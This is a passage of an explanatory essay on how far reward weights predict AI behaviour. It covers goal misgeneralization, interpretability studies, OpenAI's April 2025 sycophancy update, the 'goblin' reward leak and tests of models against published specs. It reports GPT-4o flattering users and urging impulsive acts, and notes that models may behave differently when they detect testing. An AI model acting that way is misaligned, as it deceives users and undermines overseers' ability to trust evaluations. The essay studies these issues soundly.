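Newer work shows that 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, a share of about 1% was enough in one world, but the other two needed about 10%.

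They also proved that a small share of separating levels can fail to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops when the policy's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If separating levels make up 1% of training, failing at all of them lowers the average by at most 0.01, so a policy with the wrong goal can pass. At 10%, the loss could be up to 0.1, which is more than the 0.02 allowed.

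Their remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on exactly the levels that separate the wrong goal from the right one, so it trains on those levels more often. In the world where cheese usually lay in a corner, every regret-based method they tried worked with a 1% share of such levels.

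However, the methods need a good estimate of the best possible return. In the world with keys and chests, one method used the highest return seen so far in each level as its estimate. This was often too low, and the method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need at least one separating level to start from, or a program that can create one by editing other levels. Finally, the reward has to be correct in those rare levels, where designers may have checked it least.

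If the training program logged each reward term, an auditor can check, before testing the agent, how often any two terms favoured different outcomes. For pairs that rarely or never did, the auditor should stage situations in which they do. The result will show how this agent generalises, but retraining could change it, because training on the original reward did not favour either goal. A designer who cares which goal the agent follows should add these situations to the training set.

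There will be some separations that nobody anticipates. The log covers only the terms that the designer wrote down, which did not include "reach the right-hand end".

### Whether people can read the measurements

Someone has to interpret the per-term values before comparing them with behaviour, and several studies have tested how well non-experts do this. Anderson and colleagues asked 124 students with no background in AI to predict the agent's action at 14 decisions in the strategy game, and showed them what it did after each prediction. One group saw nothing more. Another saw bars showing the per-term values of each action, a third saw maps of which parts of the game most affected the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both.

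At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, but those who saw only one did not. The bars helped people find a fault, the agent's "paranoia". Only eight participants noticed it, and all of them had seen the bars.

Predicting the next action was harder, and more information sometimes made predictions worse. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the fewest correct predictions and the group with neither made the most. At another decision, every participant who had seen only the bars was wrong. Understanding an agent's general priorities evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can predict its next action.

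Videos of what would have happened can make the bars more useful. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, report two studies, with 90 and 50 participants, in which people judged an agent's priorities better with bars and paired videos together than with either alone. The fuller account by Amitai and colleagues gives scores for a driving game, after they excluded people who failed attention checks or finished too quickly:

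| What participants saw | Correct, 115 people who each saw one type | Correct, 49 people who saw all three types |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent's own choices | 31% | Not tested |
| Paired videos of the chosen and second-best action | 42% | 40% |
| Bars for each reward term | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and paired videos | 64% | 63% |

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. Among the 49 who used all three types, 53% ranked the combination last. Confidence also didn't differ significantly between the types, so a reviewer who feels sure after reading a chart may be no more accurate than one who doesn't.

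Close priorities were particularly hard to read. In the 2022 driving study by Septon and colleagues, even the most successful group was right only 55% of the time about an agent with two similar priorities. The results were worse for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills:

| What participants saw | Correctly ranked ghosts above pills |
|---|---|
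| Bars, high-stakes moments | 31% |
| Videos, high-stakes moments | 30% |
| Bars, random moments | 20% |
| Videos, random moments | 12% |

Participants could choose either term or say that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would have given about 33%. Participants did no better than chance on this question with any of the explanations. An auditor who needs to know which of two nearly equal terms ranks higher should calculate the difference instead of judging it from a chart.

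Another problem with the scores from the driving game is that the correct answers seem to come from the reward weights the researchers gave each agent, such as 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes. If training produced an agent that traded these off differently, a participant who read its behaviour correctly would have lost marks for it. Staged conflicts would provide a better answer key, because they measure the agent's priorities whether or not those match the weights.

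## Deciding how far to trust a designer's stated objectives

People who rely on an agent can rarely test how it handles conflicting goals or read its reward code. Often they have only a statement from the company that built it, such as "we trained it to put safety first". That statement combines the claims that safety had the highest reward weight, that the agent prioritized safety in training, and that it will do so in use. A company can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

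### Three claims in one sentence

The word "first" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss of safety. A weighted sum can't express this, because with any finite weight on safety, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs the loss. The warehouse robot, for example, earns more reward by having a near miss if that saves more than fifty steps. A designer who wants a strict order needs a constraint or a threshold. If the designer only means that safety matters a great deal, they should be able to say how much gain elsewhere would make up for a given loss of safety.

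The same ambiguity arises in written guidance. The AI company Anthropic asks its Claude language models to be safe, ethical, compliant with its guidelines and helpful, and to "generally" prioritize these in that order when they conflict. "Generally" allows exceptions but doesn't specify how large a gain in helpfulness would justify one.

Readers can check the claim about weights against the documented reward terms and weights, plus the details needed to work out the trade-offs the weights imply, such as the discount factor. Readers also need to know how the training algorithm combines the terms, because methods such as GDPO and MO-GRPO change how much each term counts.

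Checking the claim about choices in training requires measuring the trained agent, for example by staging conflicts and recording when the robot leaves the busy aisle. Even with correct weights, the robot may leave too late, because training may have stopped early or rarely produced conflicts between safety and other goals.

The claim about use is a prediction about situations that nobody has recorded yet. It can be false even when the other two claims are true, and goal misgeneralisation is one reason. A language model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, as Anthropic warns about its own audits. The finished product may also have features that were absent during training, such as a memory of the user's earlier conversations.

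An agent that passes every test may still fail often in use. If it fails in a share *p* of conflicts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. At that rate, a robot that meets a thousand such conflicts a day could fail in up to about ten of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the robot will meet.

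Good behaviour in use doesn't establish the other claims either. A robot whose reward has no safety term will avoid people if the empty corridor happens to be the shortest way, but it will go through the busy aisle once someone opens a shorter route there.

### The flattery update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong.

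OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company says these signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

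A reward signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one. If a designer adds a user-feedback signal that favours flattery by 0.6 points, the candid answer still leads by 0.4. A different change that favours flattery by 0.5 points would, on its own, leave the candid answer ahead by 0.5. If the designer makes both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes this pattern. It tests many adjustments separately and then combines them, and it says each had looked beneficial on its own.

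OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model before launch generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both, so the trial was a poor check on the new signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

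OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But no launch test tracked sycophancy, so the company had no measurement of whether the model met this stated objective.

OpenAI did not publish the weights before or after the update, what the primary signal measured, or how the model's score on each signal changed during training. It also did not report retraining the model without the new signal. Its explanation is plausible and comes from people who could see the data, but outsiders can't check it. They can't tell whether the new signal's weight was too high, its scores varied more than expected, or the other changes caused most of the harm, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

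### Tracing the goblins to one reward

A year later, OpenAI published a more detailed investigation of a much less serious problem. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew with later models.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

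The instructions alone could have caused that, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It took answers that the model had written during training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. For each reward signal, the comparison amounts to

uplift = average score of answers with the word − average score of answers without it

Suppose several answers explain the same piece of code. If answers with and without goblins both average 0.9 for correctness, the correctness signal has an uplift of zero and doesn't encourage the model to mention goblins. If answers with goblins average 0.8 for nerdiness and those without average 0.6, the uplift is 0.2. Comparing answers to the same task is important because some tasks invite playful writing. Across different tasks, goblins and high scores could occur together even if mentioning goblins never raised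 an answer's score.

The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The method compares two choices term by term, like the comparisons for control agents, but it needs no critic because each signal has already scored the finished answers.

An answer that mentions goblins may also be more playful throughout, so the comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness. An engineer could test this by replacing only the word and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also leaves out the size of the uplift, the weight on the Nerdy reward and the results for the other signals, so nobody outside the company can work out how strongly training pushed the model towards goblins.

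The spread of the goblin habit matters more to anyone judging a stated objective. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so the reward's weight was in effect zero elsewhere. Yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that the model's own answers helped spread the habit. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and engineers later used model-written answers as training examples.

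Removing the reward did not immediately end the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it launched without a Nerdy personality. OpenAI then gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention them. So a list of the current reward terms may not explain a model's current behaviour, and a term meant for one setting can change behaviour in others.

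### Comparing behaviour with a published document

Developers of language models seldom publish reward weights. Some publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and researchers have tested models against these documents by making them choose between values. Because these tests compare behaviour with a document rather than a reward, a mismatch doesn't show which step failed. A sentence in the document might have become a reward term, a set of example answers or nothing. The Future of Life Institute objected in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic's mixture of training methods left it unclear how much each method influenced the final behaviour.

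The document that states the designer's objectives may be flawed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict. One asked for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered, and the researchers measured how much their answers differed. For samples of these requests, three of the twelve models judged whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models being judged.

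The judges flagged all five answers as violations for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most with one another. The researchers trace many of these cases to contradictions in the document. For example, answering a risky question may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions. If no answer complies, a violation is weak evidence about the model's priorities.

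The result also depends on the judge. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits 16 models from six developers, focuses on cases where the judge comes from the same developer as the model it judges. This tests whether a developer's models and document are consistent, but a model will pass if it and the judge misread a rule in the same way.

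OpenAI has since published its own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution that these totals don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often similar requests occur. Each part has fewer than three prompts on average, so a model that always broke one rule would typically lose less than half a percentage point, even if that rule were the most important in the document. The results for separate sections are more useful but still coarse.

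Measuring a model's priorities requires watching its choices, not just asking about them. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles and wrote 3,000 dilemmas around them. In one, an AI can report that another AI faked medical results, or hide this to protect research that might save patients. They treated each choice as a win for one set of values over another and ranked the values using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also asked two models directly which values they prioritize.

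The models' stated rankings disagreed with the rankings shown by their choices. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked, but first when they had to choose.

However, a ranking of this kind depends on what is at stake in the dilemmas. The warehouse robot puts energy above safety on every quiet trip and safety above energy on every busy one, so its overall ranking depends on the mix of trips. A privacy ranking could also change if the dilemmas involved smaller breaches of privacy. Nor can a ranking show how much of one value a model would give up for another.

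The priorities a model expresses also depend on how researchers ask. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire with their answers to concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, all ten gave relatively more weight to tradition and to the welfare of people close at hand, and nine gave less to conformity. The researchers also assigned roles, telling models to support a value, stay neutral or oppose it. The scores followed that order, from highest to lowest, in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Developers may want models to follow assigned roles, but testing without roles then won't show which priorities a product that uses them will express.

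*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that answer format also affects models' priorities, which shift between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. It therefore poses the same conflict in formats ranging from a single word to several rounds of tool use. Changing the setting can have a smaller effect. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently chose safety over transparency, though slightly less often when the setting was a bank.

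*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) isolates the effect of a written rule using 259 requests that each involve two conflicting values. The researchers keep each request the same but reverse the rule about which value comes first. If a model's choice doesn't change when the rule does, the rule probably isn't controlling it, even if the choice complies with one version. However, this tests instructions the model can read at the time, not priorities from training.

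In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied the training of small models. They added short reflections based on a written constitution to about a tenth of the documents used to teach a model to predict text. One model saw the reflections throughout this stage and another only at the end. The reflections and the later training were identical, and no reward weights were involved. On Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, the first model ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The second favoured learning and creativity, as did models that had never seen the reflections. In a smaller version of the experiment, all the models ranked the values in much the same order. So the same document and added text produced different priorities depending on when the model saw the text and how large the training run was.

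Records of real use are the most direct evidence for a designer's claim about how a model behaves in use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. After controlling for topic, task and the values the user expressed, it found that Claude still leaned more towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately choose such differences. The shifts between models were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the measurements cover general tendencies more than hard conflicts. Still, they show that a developer can find differences in use that the document stating its objectives never mentions.

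### What the gap means

One well-supported response to a gap between weights and behaviour is to treat it as a design error. Simple arithmetic is enough to identify driving rewards that allow too many crashes, and rewarding short answers only when they are correct helped a language model keep its accuracy. OpenAI could also find the source of the goblins because it scored each signal separately.

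Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, argue more broadly for giving agents several explicit objectives, so that each can limit the damage from pursuing another. For example, an objective for human autonomy could stop an agent from making people happy by keeping them in a comfortable cage. A commenter on their essay adds that listing values separately lets people inspect them, which a single total doesn't allow.

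But Smith and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the problem of scaling the objectives so that none dominates. More objectives can also make behaviour harder to predict, because ten terms have 45 pairs that might conflict, while five have only 10. OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal to try to make the reward more complete, and it apparently upset a balance that had been working.

Turner goes further and denies that a reward describes what the agent will aim at. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and GRPO belongs to the same family. In these methods, the reward affects the model only through the training update:

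change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(answer)

A is the advantage and π(answer) is the probability the model gives to its answer. The update makes an answer more or less likely, and nothing in the formula requires the model to represent the reward or want it. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but doesn't necessarily make the robot want the button pressed.

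Turner argues that when training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek the goal. Similarly, in CoinRun, running to the right-hand wall earned the same reward as seeking the coin. In their work on learned optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective used to train a network from one that the network may come to pursue.

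Not everyone accepts this. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. Part of the dispute is about words. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success used in training from the state an agent tries to bring about, and points out that only the second still operates after training ends.

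Whether an agent uses the reward weights when it acts depends on the algorithm. An agent that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of per-term values uses the weights in every choice, although those values may be wrong. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't choose its outputs by computing such a sum, so saying that it "puts a weight of 5 on safety" only describes how someone trained it.

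Reward weights are still useful despite Turner's argument. LinkedIn's notification agents sent more notifications as the weight on visits rose, whatever their aims. The argument weakens the claim about use more than the claim about training, because agents with different aims can behave identically until the situation changes.

A third response is to ignore the weights and judge only outcomes. Engineers usually choose weights by trial and error, many different weights can produce the same policy, and changing the algorithm can change the policy even when the weights stay fixed. On this view, the public would learn very little from seeing the weights. Hayes and colleagues similarly advise choosing among finished policies by their results, and Guo and Wolfe grade answers without referring to the rewards behind them.

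The flattery update is a problem for this view because the outcome tests looked good. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that OpenAI should have tested for flattery, and that the weights alone wouldn't have revealed it either. But the list of reward terms would have helped, because anyone who knew that OpenAI had added a reward for user approval would have had reason to check whether the model was seeking approval in bad ways. In the goblin case, outcomes showed that something was wrong and where, and the scores for each reward signal showed why.

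Measured behaviour should therefore count for more than reward weights when deciding whether to use an agent as it is. Reward weights and terms become more useful when choosing what to test, explaining a failure or predicting the effect of the next change.

### What a designer could publish

A developer who wants others to believe that it put safety first could publish evidence for each of the three claims. For the warehouse robot, the whole disclosure might fit in a small table:

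| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Terms and weights | Delivery 10, near miss −5, step −0.1, no discounting. One near miss counts as much as fifty steps. |
| Results for each term | Per 100 trips: 100 deliveries, 9 near misses, 1,200 steps. |
| Measured trade-off | The robot switches to the long route when the chance of a near miss reaches 0.4, with 50 trials at each setting. |
| Situations tested | Quiet and busy aisles in one building, where everyone wore a safety vest. |

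These results are what we would expect if 90 of the trips are quiet and 10 are busy, as in the earlier example. A warehouse manager who reads them may decide that "safety first" should mean fewer than nine near misses in a hundred trips. The last row is also a warning for a buyer whose visitors don't wear vests.

Developers need to disclose more for language models. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that they report a test result for every behaviour in their published documents, or explain why there is none. They would also publish results from real use, collect their reports of serious violations in one place and describe how they try to make models comply. OpenAI's two accounts are useful examples of incident reports, but neither includes the weights or enough results for each reward signal to let readers check the diagnosis.

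Chan also warns that outsiders may be unable to verify the figures, and that a difference between 95% and 98% compliance may mean little. It is easier to test whether a model ever produces banned content than whether it balances two principles well. Chan adds that pressure to report high compliance could lead developers to write vaguer documents.

Measuring trade-offs would make a developer's stated objectives somewhat easier to assess. For example, a developer could vary the severity of a threat, keep the breach of privacy the same, and report how often the model discloses private information at each level. Readers could then see the trade-off and disagree with it, which they can't do if the developer reports only that the model balances privacy and safety correctly 95% of the time. Because priorities shift with roles and formats, the developer should repeat the test with the instructions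 and tools that the product uses.

Some developers will regard their reward terms and weights as trade secrets. They could show these to an outside auditor and publish the behavioural results, along with the auditor's view of whether the results are consistent with the reward terms and weights. They would also have to repeat the measurements after each update. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, all under the same model name.
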